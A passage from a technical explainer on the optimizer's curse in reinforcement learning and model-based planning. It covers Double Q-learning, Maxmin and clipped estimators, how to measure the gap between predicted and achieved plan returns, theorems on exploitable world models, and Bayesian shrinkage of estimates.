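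The second set of estimates also requires data. If the two sets have to split the data that produced the original predictions, the variance of the noise in each set doubles, and the chosen plan achieves only 114.5 on average. The double estimator then understates the best plan's return by 10.6 points, while the highest of the original predictions overstated it by 10.4. Splitting the data therefore doesn't improve the estimate of the best available return. It does give an unbiased estimate of the chosen plan's return, but it lowers the average return achieved by about three points.

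### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning applies this rule to every training target. It keeps two tables of action values, Q_A and Q_B, and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose an action a in state s using both tables, for instance by taking the action with the highest average value most of the time and a random action otherwise.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′, and pick one of the tables at random to update.
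3. If the pick is Q_A, find the action a* with the highest Q_A value in s′, and move Q_A(s, a) towards r + γ · Q_B(s′, a*).
4. If the pick is Q_B, do the same with the roles of the tables exchanged.

Each experience trains only one of the two tables, which keeps their errors largely separate, but an error in one eventually reaches both because each table's targets contain values from the other. In the roulette simulation, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning and did not underestimate noticeably. The bets there are nearly tied, and the double estimator has no bias when options are tied.

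When the options differ, underestimation can build up along a chain of states, as overestimation does. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured both errors at the start of three simple tasks. One was a small grid where each step before the goal pays −12 or +10 with equal probability. The others were blackjack and CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task for which they used neural networks.

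| Task | Error of Q-learning | Error of Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | +14.43 | −7.22 |
| Blackjack | +0.008 | −0.080 |
| CartPole | +1,459.3 | −131.9 |

The correct starting values are only about 0.36 in the grid and 181 in CartPole, so both errors are large. In the grid, ordinary Q-learning with a constant learning rate of 0.05 was off by less than 0.1. A small learning rate averages over many noisy rewards, which leaves less error for the maximum to select. However, a good rate for one task may be poor for another.

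Researchers disagree about how much Double Q-learning slows learning. Van Hasselt argued that it uses data as efficiently as Q-learning, since the agent can consult both tables when it acts. Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, report that it converges more slowly when rewards vary little, because each table receives only half the updates. Their alternative keeps one table and uses the difference between its successive versions to choose the action. They prove that, in an idealised setting, the resulting bias lies between those of the single and double estimators. Removing the bias completely requires a parameter that depends on the problem and is unknown in practice.

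### From Double DQN to Deep Double Q-learning

Most real problems have too many states to store the action values in a table. DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, trains a neural network to estimate these values from the screen images of Atari games. It computes its targets with a "target network", a copy of the main network that it updates only at intervals, so that the targets do not shift after every training step.

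In their 2016 paper, van Hasselt and colleagues measured how far DQN's estimates exceeded the returns its agents then earned, a gap that corresponds to the expected disappointment. They found overestimation in all 49 games. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates began to climb.

Double DQN corrects for overestimation by changing one part of the target. The main network chooses the action in the next state, and the target network supplies its value. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester 100 per cent, the median score across games rose from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent. The score rose from about 6,000 to 15,150 in Asterix but fell from about 8,300 to 4,100 in Centipede.

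Double DQN only partly separates choosing an action from valuing it, because the target network is an older copy of the main network and has many of the same errors. Immediately after each copy, the two networks are identical, so the target is the same as in Q-learning. Partly for this reason, Van Hasselt and colleagues tripled the interval between copies in a tuned version of the algorithm. When Nagarajan and colleagues tested Double DQN on 57 Atari games nearly a decade later, it still overestimated in all but one of them.

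Their own method, Deep Double Q-learning, is closer to the original algorithm. It trains two value functions, each with targets that use the other's values. The two functions learn from different random batches drawn from the same store of past experience, and they share a neural network except for its output layer. Deep Double Q-learning reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47. Its interquartile mean score, which ignores the top and bottom quarters of the results, was 31 per cent higher.

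Nagarajan and colleagues then separated the two functions further. With two entirely separate networks, the estimates often became too low, and the improvement over Double DQN fell from 31 to 23 per cent. Giving each network its own store of experience as well lowered the estimates again and made play substantially worse. More independence reduced overestimation in these tests, but the networks lost shared features and data that helped them learn.

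Deep Double Q-learning also updates its network half as often as Double DQN, which could by itself slow the build-up of errors. Nagarajan and colleagues checked this on 11 games by doubling the update rate. Overestimation was still lower than with Double DQN, although play got worse.

### Taking the minimum of several estimates

Other methods keep several value functions and use the lowest estimate. The best known is clipped double Q-learning, part of a 2018 method called TD3 for robots and other systems with continuous actions. Because these systems have too many possible actions to compare, a policy network learns to propose actions with high estimated values. Two value functions each estimate the proposed action's value, and the target uses the lower estimate.

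In clipped double Q-learning, as Nagarajan and colleagues explain, both functions evaluate an action from the same policy and train on the same data towards the same target. Neither provides an independent check on the other, so the method is not a double estimator despite its name. It relies on taking the minimum of the two estimates to offset the upward bias.

Maxmin Q-learning makes the offset adjustable. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-Learning*, keep K estimates of each action value, take the lowest of the K for each action, and put the highest of these minimums in the target. They extend Thrun and Schwartz's calculation to this rule. With n equally good actions and independent errors between −ε and ε, the average error in the target is

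γ · ε · (1 − 2t), where t is the product of j/(j + 1/K) for j = 1, …, n

This reduces to Thrun and Schwartz's formula when K = 1 and falls towards −γε as K grows. The table gives its values in units of γε.

| Number of estimates K | Error with 3 actions | Error with 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.82 |
| 2 | +0.09 | +0.46 |
| 3 | −0.16 | +0.19 |
| 4 | −0.31 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.68 | −0.50 |

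Four estimates remove the bias when there are ten actions, but they overcorrect when there are three. The right K also depends on the shape of the errors and on how much the actions differ, which the designer rarely knows. The table keeps ε fixed, but if the K estimates share a fixed amount of data, ε grows with the square root of K. In *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging*, Schmitt-Förster and Sutter (2024) object that Maxmin generally needs many estimates to remove the overestimation. Fewer are enough in the formula because it assumes independent errors. When the estimates make similar mistakes, their minimum is not much lower than any one of them. Schmitt-Förster and Sutter instead average the estimates and subtract a penalty of adjustable size.

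All these methods change only how the target is built. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to what else affects how value estimates change when they are trained on one another.

### Settling at a poor solution

*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-state example to show that low estimates can sustain themselves. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 1.1 per step, or earn 1 and move to the second state, where it earns 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, always staying is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. Each learned action value differs from its target by a random amount between −1 and 1.

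Suppose the current estimate for the first state is 100.16. Staying then appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16, or 100.26, only slightly more than the 100 from moving. The errors are large enough to reverse this order, so staying has the higher value under the first value function only 62 per cent of the time. The second function's value for the chosen action is correct on average, so the new estimate for the state averages 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100, which is again 100.16, and does not tend to rise to 110.

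Ren and colleagues found three such fixed points, at 100.16, 101.16 and 110. Once the value of the second state has settled at 100, estimates for the first state drift on average towards 100.16 if they start below 101.16, and towards 110 if they start above it. At 110 the gap between the two actions is 10, too large for the errors to reverse.

Each fixed point is the true value of the policy that results when errors disturb the choice. The estimate of 100.16 is therefore correct for an agent that often leaves the better state by mistake, and in this sense the double estimator is unbiased for the option chosen. The example is consistent with van Hasselt's proof that Double Q-learning converges to the optimal values, because van Hasselt assumes a lookup table whose errors vanish as data accumulates, while Ren and colleagues assume errors that persist, as they tend to with neural networks. Ren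 and colleagues also found multiple fixed points for clipped double Q-learning, in a slightly different example. Their paper left open whether ordinary Q-learning can have them.

### When overestimation harms the policy

Overestimation leaves the policy unchanged if it raises the estimated values of all competing actions equally. DQN slightly overestimated its returns in Pong and still played optimally. The policy gets worse when overestimation is greater for inferior actions, for instance because they lead to noisier states or to more decisions, each of which takes a maximum over estimated values.

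Overestimated values can help an agent that is still exploring. Lan and colleagues built a task in which one action ends the episode with a reward of zero and another leads to a state with eight noisy options. When the noisy options had a positive average reward, overestimation led the agent to explore them, and Q-learning found the right policy fastest. Double Q-learning underestimated them and settled on a worse policy. When their average reward was negative, Double Q-learning was fastest, while Q-learning wasted time exploring them.

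Overestimation helps exploration only by luck. Some exploration methods add a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried, and shrink the bonus as the agent learns more about them. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimates appear only after an update, so they can inflate the values of actions the agent already treats as well understood.

Underestimation can also lower returns. In Wagenbach and Sabatelli's blackjack experiment, Double Q-learning undervalued drawing another card, so it stopped drawing too early and earned less than Q-learning with a small constant learning rate.

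An agent that learns by acting can also correct its overestimates. It tries the overrated action, receives less than it expected and lowers its estimate. This correction fails if the agent never takes the action, as happens when it learns from a fixed set of recorded data or when something other than the value function chooses its actions.

### Planners that add a learned value

Many planners simulate only a few steps and use a learned value function for the rest of the future. TD-MPC2, a widely used planner of this kind, scores a three-step plan as

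r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ · Q(s₃, a₃)

The world model predicts the three rewards and the state s₃, and a policy network supplies the action a₃. A short rollout limits how much model error accumulates and keeps the number of possible plans manageable.

If the end value is too high, so is the plan's score. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that discounting reduces this error as the rollout gets longer, but the reduction is slight over a few steps. With γ = 0.99, an error of 100 in the end value still adds 97 to the score after three steps, and halving the error takes 69 steps. The planner then makes its own selection among the plans, favouring those that end in states with the most inflated values.

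Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared TD-MPC2's learned values with the returns its policy network earned. The values were 15 per cent too high for a hopping robot with four control inputs, 231 per cent too high for a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159 per cent too high for a running humanoid with 61.

According to Lin and colleagues, these errors persist because the planner chooses the actions that the robot executes, while the training targets use the values of actions that the policy network would choose. If the network would take an overrated action that the planner never takes, the data contain nothing to correct that action's value. The error remains until the planner reaches a state from which the overrated outcome looks best, and then it affects the planner's choice too.

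Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this matters for performance. They started from MR.Q, a method that learns a model but acts directly with its policy network, and added the search procedure from TD-MPC2. Performance fell on every task they compared except Ant, a four-legged robot. Search helped TD-MPC2 on nearly all of the DeepMind Control tasks, although the two methods' models were about equally accurate. The difference came from the value estimates, since adding search to MR.Q caused overestimation in nearly every task, even relative to the returns the planner itself earned.

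Their remedy was to train ten value functions and use the lowest estimate, both in the training targets and in scoring plans. Their method, MRS.Q, also makes a few smaller changes. The table gives average scores on four sets of simulated robot tasks. Each row has its own scale, and higher is better.

| Tasks | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
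| DeepMind Control | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

In further tests, going back to two value functions lowered the Gym score by 0.63. Using the minimum of the ten values in training but their average when scoring plans lowered it by 0.33, so correcting the training targets alone was not enough. Performance stopped improving at about ten functions. Maintaining them while searching at every step takes far more computation than acting with MR.Q's policy network. On the DeepMind Control tasks, where rewards are frequent and episodes do not end early, MRS.Q did slightly worse than MR.Q, which does not search.

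Values can be overestimated even when the world model is perfect. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes one such case, an "edge-of-reach" failure in methods that learn from recorded data. Short simulated rollouts can end in states whose values training never updates directly. The targets still use these values, which leads to large overestimates.

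The error in the end value can be negative. In tests on a running dog, *Dream-MPC* (2026) applied the value function of a TD-MPC2 agent, trained without planning, to the actions of a much stronger policy. The predicted returns were nearly the same for every episode and far too low, probably because the agent had never experienced such high returns. A planner that relies on a value function like this may reject good plans because the function undervalues the states they lead to.

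## Measuring the gap between predicted and achieved return in a planner

A plan's predicted return can be too high because the world model overestimates the return of every plan, because a learned value at the end of the plan is too high, or because the planner chose the plan for its high predicted return. Only the last is the optimizer's curse. A log of predicted and achieved returns mixes all three, and separating them requires executing some plans that the planner did not choose. This is easiest in a simulator that can return to a saved state, because different plans can then start from the same state. Where extra executions are impossible, off-policy evaluation estimates a plan's return from recorded data.

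### The procedure

The measurement has five steps.

1. Each time the planner executes a plan, record the starting state, the plan and its predicted return.
2. Execute the whole plan from that state and add up its rewards, using the same number of steps and the same discounting as the prediction. The predicted return minus this sum is the plan's gap. If the environment is random, average the sum over several runs.
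3. From the same state, execute candidates drawn at random, ignoring their scores, and calculate their gaps in the same way.
4. Subtract the average gap of the random candidates from the average gap of the chosen plans. The remainder is the part due to selection.
5. Repeat the measurement at several search budgets, for example with 300, 3,000 and 30,000 candidates per plan.

If the goal is an image, the planner's score is a predicted distance to the goal, and the gap is the real distance minus the predicted one. The real distance comes from encoding an image of the state the robot reaches, so both distances are in the same units.

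Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, point out that a CEM planner executes the mean of the final elites but never scores it, so computing that plan's predicted return requires one more pass through the model. Logging the top candidate's score instead would mean comparing one plan's predicted return with another plan's achieved return.

The random candidates are a control for error shared by all plans. Suppose that in the earlier example of 100 plans, where achieved returns and prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 10, the model also overrates every plan by 10 points. The chosen plans then have an average gap of 27.7 points and the random candidates a gap of 10, so selection accounts for the other 17.7. With 100 independent starting states, this difference can be estimated to within about 2.5 points using one random candidate per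 state, or about 1.7 using eight. States from the same episode resemble each other, so the precision depends more on the number of episodes than on the number of steps.

The result also depends on which stage of the search the random candidates come from. The last CEM batch has already been through several rounds of selection. In the earlier two-batch example, the final plan had a gap of 22.7 and a typical member of the second batch had a gap of 17.7, so the difference of 5.0 measures only the effect of the final pick. The planner draws the first batch before it has any scores, so a typical member has a gap of zero, and using that batch as the control gives the full 22.7 that the search produced.

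First-batch candidates are mostly aimless, and a model may make different errors about purposeful plans. The maze-robot tests by Liu and colleagues included searched plans, recorded action sequences, and plans from a network trained to propose actions that lead from the current state to a given goal. The network's plans had an average gap of 1.2, compared with 1.9 for the recorded sequences, so aiming at a goal does not by itself make the predictions optimistic.

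A gap caused by selection should grow with the search budget, while a gap caused by shared error should not. Liu and colleagues tracked their gradient search at 720 states. The real distance from the goal fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps and then levelled off, at 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, so the gap grew from 8.6 to 16.7 over the search.

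Jia and colleagues gave a CEM planner four times as many candidates and compared the changes in predicted and real cost. On Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the two changes tended to go together, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.24 for two world models. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but the correlations were −0.10 and −0.02. Most of the extra search there improved the predicted cost without improving the real cost. For the second model, the difference in correlation between Push-T and Metaworld could be due to chance.

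### What distorts the comparison

Most planners replan before they finish a plan, so the rewards that follow a prediction come from the opening actions of many plans. Replanning usually corrects mistakes, which raises the achieved return and hides part of the gap. On PointMaze, where the planner steers a ball through a maze, Zhang and Li found that a small search succeeded in 61.8 per cent of episodes when the planner carried out a single plan, and in 89.6 per cent when it replanned. Replanning can also widen the gap. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) attributes some of the drops in return that occur when the planner searches harder to plans that look good when it makes them but not after it replans.

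Running the chosen plan to its end in a second copy of the simulation avoids the problem without disturbing the main episode. Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, did this every ten steps for a Push-T planner with 12-step plans. The better-trained version of the model predicted an average of 10.9 pixels of progress per plan, but the plans achieved an average of 1.2. The same planner, replanning after every action, still covered 78.4 per cent of the block's target area, so its whole-episode results gave little indication of how wrong the individual predictions were.

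A learned terminal value causes a different difficulty. If a plan's score includes a value V for everything after step N, the gap has two parts:

predicted − achieved = Σ γᵏ(r̂ₖ − rₖ) + γᴺ · [V(ŝ_N) − G_N]

Here r̂ₖ and rₖ are the predicted and actual rewards at step k, with k running from 0 to N − 1. The predicted state after N steps is ŝ_N, and G_N is the return the agent earns from then on. Adding up only N steps of actual rewards leaves out G_N, which counts the whole terminal value as error.

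Evaluating V at the state s_N that the agent actually reaches splits the second part again into V(ŝ_N) − V(s_N), which comes from the world model, and V(s_N) − G_N, which comes from the value function. G_N depends on which policy acts after step N. If the planner performs better than the policy whose returns V estimates, V will look too low even if it is accurate for that policy.

Truncated episodes inflate the measured gap. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.99, so a correct prediction is 100. If a time limit stops the run after 100 steps, the recorded return is only 63.4, and the prediction appears to be 36.6 too high. But if an episode ends because the agent fails, the later rewards really are zero, and the low return should count against the plan.

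### Optimism under successive convexification

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) reports a measurement in which all three complications arise. A simulated point robot earns reward for approaching a goal and a bonus of 1 for reaching it, after which the goal moves. The episode ends if the robot violates a safety constraint, for instance by entering a hazard. The world model and its terminal value function were trained only on recorded data.

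Successive convexification replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current plan, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the improved plan. Because the method follows the model's gradients, it might find plans with more inflated predictions than a sampling planner would. Younger compared successive convexification with MPPI, CEM, and a hybrid that starts from the result of a small MPPI search.

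Younger measures optimism as the predicted return of each executed plan, including the terminal value, minus the discounted return the robot received from that step on. The planners replanned at every step, so the measure includes the effect of replanning.

| Planning horizon (steps) | Average gap, range across planners | Average gap, successive convexification alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 to 2.19 | 2.05 |
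| 20 | 2.20 to 2.44 | 2.44 |
| 30 | 2.41 to 2.56 | 2.56 |

These gaps are large for the task. With a 20-step horizon, the hybrid planner's undiscounted return over a whole episode averaged 2.34.

Younger attributes the gap to how the terminal value was fitted. An ordinary least-squares fit penalises errors in both directions equally and so estimates the average. Younger used an expectile fit, which weights errors by 0.7 when the value is too low and 0.3 when it is too high, so the result lies above the average value of the recorded actions. This is meant to approximate what the best recorded actions would earn without evaluating actions absent from the data. All the planners used the same value function, which would raise their predictions by similar amounts. If one planner exploited the model's errors more than the others, its gap should have been clearly larger. The hybrid's gap was within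 the range of MPPI and CEM at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it at 30, a difference that could easily be chance.

This is good evidence that the hybrid exploits the model no more than sampling does. It is weaker evidence that the planners don't exploit the model at all, because they all search for plans that end in states with high learned values. A control with random candidate plans could have separated the effect of that search from any general tendency of the learned values to overestimate return.

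A constant error in the terminal value also would not explain why the measured gap grew with the horizon. With Younger's discount factor of 0.99, the terminal value has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.74 after 30, so a constant error would produce a smaller gap at the longer horizon. However, each horizon had its own world model, so the value functions may have had different errors.

To deal with truncation, Younger counted only steps at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, which keeps the weight of the unseen rewards under 5 per cent. This cut-off also removed steps before a safety violation, where no rewards are missing. About two thirds of the violations happened in the first 300 steps, so almost none of those episodes contributed to the average. The plans that led to early violations were probably among the most overrated, and if so, the true gap is larger than the table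 shows.

### Whether the planner picked a good candidate

Zhang and Li measured how good the planner's choice was, rather than how far its reported return was inflated. Using two released visual world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, they executed the action sequences that the planners had considered. For each of 144 episodes per task, they collected 64 candidates from each of four sources: the first CEM round, the last CEM round, recorded data, and simple hand-built sequences such as constant or random actions. A candidate's true cost J was its final distance from the goal divided by the largest distance that counts as success.

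Their main statistic is the normalised regret:

Σ [J(top-scored) − J(best)] / Σ [average J − J(best)]

The sums run over episodes. A value of 0 means the model always scored the best candidate highest, and 1 means its choices were no better than random. The table gives the results for JEPA-WM.

| Task | First CEM round | Last CEM round | Recorded data | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
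| Push-T | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Wall | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Metaworld | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1.99 | 0.25 |

The model was worst at ranking the planner's own final candidates, except on Metaworld. Zhang and Li suggest that these candidates are alike because the same score has already selected them over several rounds, and that the remaining differences are the ones the score captures worst. On Metaworld, the model was even worse at ranking recorded action sequences, and its top choice among them was worse than a random pick.

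Counting successes is a more practical measure. The next table, again for JEPA-WM, gives success rates as percentages of episodes for a small search, with 5 rounds of 64 samples, and a large search, with the released setting of 30 rounds of 300. The last column is the average success rate of the final candidates.

| Task and search | Some final candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random final candidate succeeds |
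|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| PointMaze, large | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Push-T, small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| Push-T, large | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Wall, small | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
| Wall, large | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

After a small search on PointMaze, the planner usually had a successful plan among its candidates but often failed to rank it first. On Push-T and Wall, it usually had no successful plan to choose. After the large search, the top-scored candidate did about as well as a random one, so choosing by score at the end added almost nothing.

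None of these figures measures how much the planner overstates its results. The score is a distance between encoded images, and J is a physical distance from the goal, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless.

Zhang and Li also applied the planner's distance measure to the image each candidate actually reached, which removes the world model's prediction error. Normalised regret in the last round fell from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T. So on Push-T, the planner would choose poorly among the final candidates with this distance measure even if it had a perfect world model.

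Better ranking of a fixed set of candidates does not guarantee better plans either. Zhang and Li trained a scorer that halved the average regret on a fixed set of PointMaze candidates. When they used it to choose among the planner's own candidates, the planner succeeded in 28 of 48 episodes, compared with 33 under its original rule. Their study covers two models in simulation, and the candidates come only from the first decision in each episode.

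If a successful plan is already known, scoring it with the world model is a test that takes less work. Jia and colleagues did this for each task that the planner had failed. On Push-T, the model scored the known solution higher than all the recorded candidates in 17 of 20 failures, so the planner would have chosen it if the search had found it. On Metaworld, at least one candidate scored as well as the known solution in all 67 failures with the same model, so finding the solution would not have ensured that the planner chose it.

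Pandya measured both the quality of the chosen plan and the inflation in its prediction. In each of 1,911 states, models from 15 training runs chose among the same 256 candidates. For models trained only on demonstrations, the chosen plan's true cost was on average 5.93 above its predicted cost and 7.56 above the best candidate's true cost, in units of roughly one pixel. If the predictions were unbiased, the second gap could not exceed the first in expectation. The models must therefore have overstated the best candidate's cost by at least 1.63 on average. Extra training on randomly perturbed actions reduced the gaps to 2.27 and 2.77, so the overstatement was still at least 0.50.

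### Telling noise from systematic error

Retraining shows whether an overestimate is noise or systematic error. The test starts with a set of plans chosen by one model, A, whose achieved returns are known. Several new models, trained on fresh data of the same kind, then score exactly the same plans. If V_A is A's prediction for a plan, V_B is the average prediction of the new models, and μ is the achieved return, then

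V_A − μ = (V_A − V_B) + (V_B − μ)

The first term is error specific to A's training, and the second is error that recurs in each new model. In the 100-plan example, the plan A selects has a predicted return of about 135 and achieves about 118. If the new models predict 118 on average for that plan, the overestimate was noise from A's training. If they predict 130, about 12 points of the overestimate are systematic.

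The new models must score the old plans. If each new model were used to choose its own plan, its prediction for that plan would tend to be too high, even if its errors were pure noise. The new models must also be trained on new data, because changing only the random seed keeps any error due to the original sample. Pandya's 15 runs, for instance, all used the same demonstrations, so the recurring error in their predictions could still be due to chance features of those recordings.

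Agreement between the old and new models is not evidence that a prediction is right. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines choosing a policy with one model and evaluating it with another, trained on a separate sample. This can still produce spurious gains unless the models are well specified and completely unregularised. A well-specified model can represent the true relationship, and regularisation biases a model towards simpler predictions. If either condition fails, both models can have the same error, which only executing the plan will expose.

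Fresh data of the same kind can also have the same gaps. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, trained a model on 12,000 random moves in a grid where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Random moves seldom lead to the key. At pickup, the model predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door, so it scored every route through the door as if the goal were unreachable. The planner never succeeded, although the model's average errors were small. Another 12,000 random moves would probably lead to the same mistake, but data with more pickups could correct it.

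### Whether the model reverses the order of two policies

A world model can overstate returns and still rank every pair of policies correctly, in which case it chooses as well as a perfect model would. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, ask when this is possible. Let J(π) be the true return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the return that the model predicts. They call the model exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

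J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

A planner that trusts the model would then prefer π′, although π is better.

Their main theorem is an impossibility result for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy along with every policy obtained by small enough changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, a model avoids exploitability only if the policies have exactly the same ranking by predicted return as by real return, or if they all have the same real return or all have the same predicted return.

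The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises J and lowers Ĵ, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the gradients of J and Ĵ point in the same direction wherever neither is zero. Both returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this to prove that the two rankings are then identical. Restricting the planner to good policies does not help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best return.

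The theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists. The two policies might differ by a negligible amount, or a planner might never compare them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also define ε-exploitability, which requires both differences to be larger than ε. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones, over all states and actions. With an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ), their bound rules out reversals larger than

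ε = H(H − 1) / (1/δ + H − 1)

| Model error δ | Bound for H = 10 | Bound for H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 90.8 |

The highest possible return is H, so with a model error of 0.01, reversals can be as large as about 8 per cent of the maximum at the short horizon and about half of it at the long one. The bound is tight, but it describes the worst case. One badly modelled state makes δ large even if no sensible plan goes near it. It is also hard to estimate δ for a model that works from images.

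The theory assumes a finite number of states and actions, and the impossibility theorem does not cover a finite set of policies, such as a fixed batch of candidates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which conditions guarantee that an imperfect model without reversals exists for such a set.

Executing the candidate plans in a finite batch shows directly how their predicted and achieved returns differ. Jia and colleagues paired successful and failed plans for the same Metaworld task and found that the predicted cost put only 25 per cent of the pairs in the right order. The same cost, calculated from the real outcomes, ordered 98 per cent of them correctly.

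Ranking candidates well is of limited use if they are all poor. In maze tests by Liu and colleagues, the model could rank recorded action sequences, with a correlation of 0.41 between predicted and real distance, but it could not rank the plans found by gradient search. The plan it picked from the recorded sequences still ended further from the goal than the one from gradient search, at 30.1 against 24.3, because the recorded sequences had not been chosen with the goal in mind.

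## Shrinking and averaging the estimates

A planner can correct for the optimizer's curse by changing how it uses its world model's predictions, without changing the model. Shrinkage pulls each predicted return towards the return of a typical plan, more strongly when the prediction is noisier. Averaging the predictions of several models reduces the noise. Shrinkage makes the reported return more accurate but often leaves the choice of plan unchanged, while averaging can improve both.

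### Choosing by posterior mean

Smith and Winkler proposed an approach they call "disciplined skepticism", which treats an estimate as evidence about an option's true value, not as the value itself. The decision maker starts with a prior distribution, which describes how the true values of such options vary. A second distribution describes how far estimates tend to fall from the true value. Given an option's estimate, Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior distribution for that option's true value. The decision maker then chooses the option with the highest posterior mean and reports that mean as its value.

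The calculation is short when both distributions are normal. As before, let M and τ be the mean and standard deviation of the plans' achieved returns, and σ the standard deviation of the error in a predicted return V. Given V, the probability density of the achieved return μ is proportional to

exp[−(μ − M)²/(2τ²) − (V − μ)²/(2σ²)]

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean is the value of μ that makes the exponent largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (M − μ)/τ² + (V − μ)/σ² = 0, and solving for μ gives

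posterior mean = M + b · (V − M), where b = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The shrinkage factor b is how much of a plan's predicted lead over an average plan the decision maker should believe, expressed as a fraction. It is close to one when the noise is small compared with the real differences between plans, and close to zero when the noise is much larger. In the example of 100 plans, where M is 100 and τ and σ are both 10, b is one half. The predicted return for the winner shrinks from 135.5 to 117.7, which is what the winner achieves on average.

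The expected disappointment is zero for any prior, whether or not it is normal, as long as the prior is right. Let mᵢ be the posterior mean of plan i given all the predictions, and let k be the plan with the highest posterior mean. The predictions determine k, and the average achieved return of plan k, given those predictions, is mₖ by definition. The average difference between mₖ and the achieved return is therefore zero for every possible set of predictions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that no other rule based on the same predictions gives a higher average return, because no plan has a higher posterior mean than plan k.

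Choosing the plan with the highest posterior mean does not bring the curse back. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it should, because posterior means are also estimates. But they are unbiased in a different sense from raw predictions. Raw predictions are right on average over many retrainings for one plan with a fixed true value, while posterior means are right on average over many decisions in which the model made the same predictions. The decision maker knows the predictions but not the true values, so only the second property still holds after choosing the highest estimate.

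The guarantee holds on average over decisions whose true values follow the prior, but it can fail for a particular set of options. For the three options that are all worth zero, a prior with mean zero and τ = 1 halves the winning estimate from 0.85 to 0.42, which is still too high. When the options' true values are far apart, the winner's posterior mean is too low on average. Over many decisions, the overestimates and underestimates cancel.

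### When shrinkage changes the choice

If every prediction is equally noisy and every plan has the same prior, the formula moves all the predictions towards M by the same proportion. Their order stays the same, and so does the choice. Unequal noise can change the order. Suppose again that plans average 100 with τ = 10, and the planner compares two of them:

| Plan | Predicted return | Noise σ | Factor b | Posterior mean |
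|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 20 | 0.2 | 106.0 |
| B | 122 | 5 | 0.8 | 117.6 |

Plan A has the higher prediction, but plan B has an 88 per cent chance of being better. Plan A would need a prediction above 188 to overtake it.

Shrinkage raises the average return by a similar amount in the earlier example, where half of the 100 plans had noise of 5 and half had noise of 20. Choosing by posterior mean earns about 120 on average, compared with about 110 when choosing by raw prediction. The return reported for the plan chosen by posterior mean is also about 120.

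### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker is supposed to get the distributions this method requires. Part of the answer is that the prior can be estimated from the candidates' predictions. Their variance is τ² + σ², so subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ², and the average prediction is an estimate of M. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. With 100 independent candidates and a known σ, the estimate of b in the running example has a standard error of about 0.07, and an error of that size would change the winner's corrected return by about 2.5 points.

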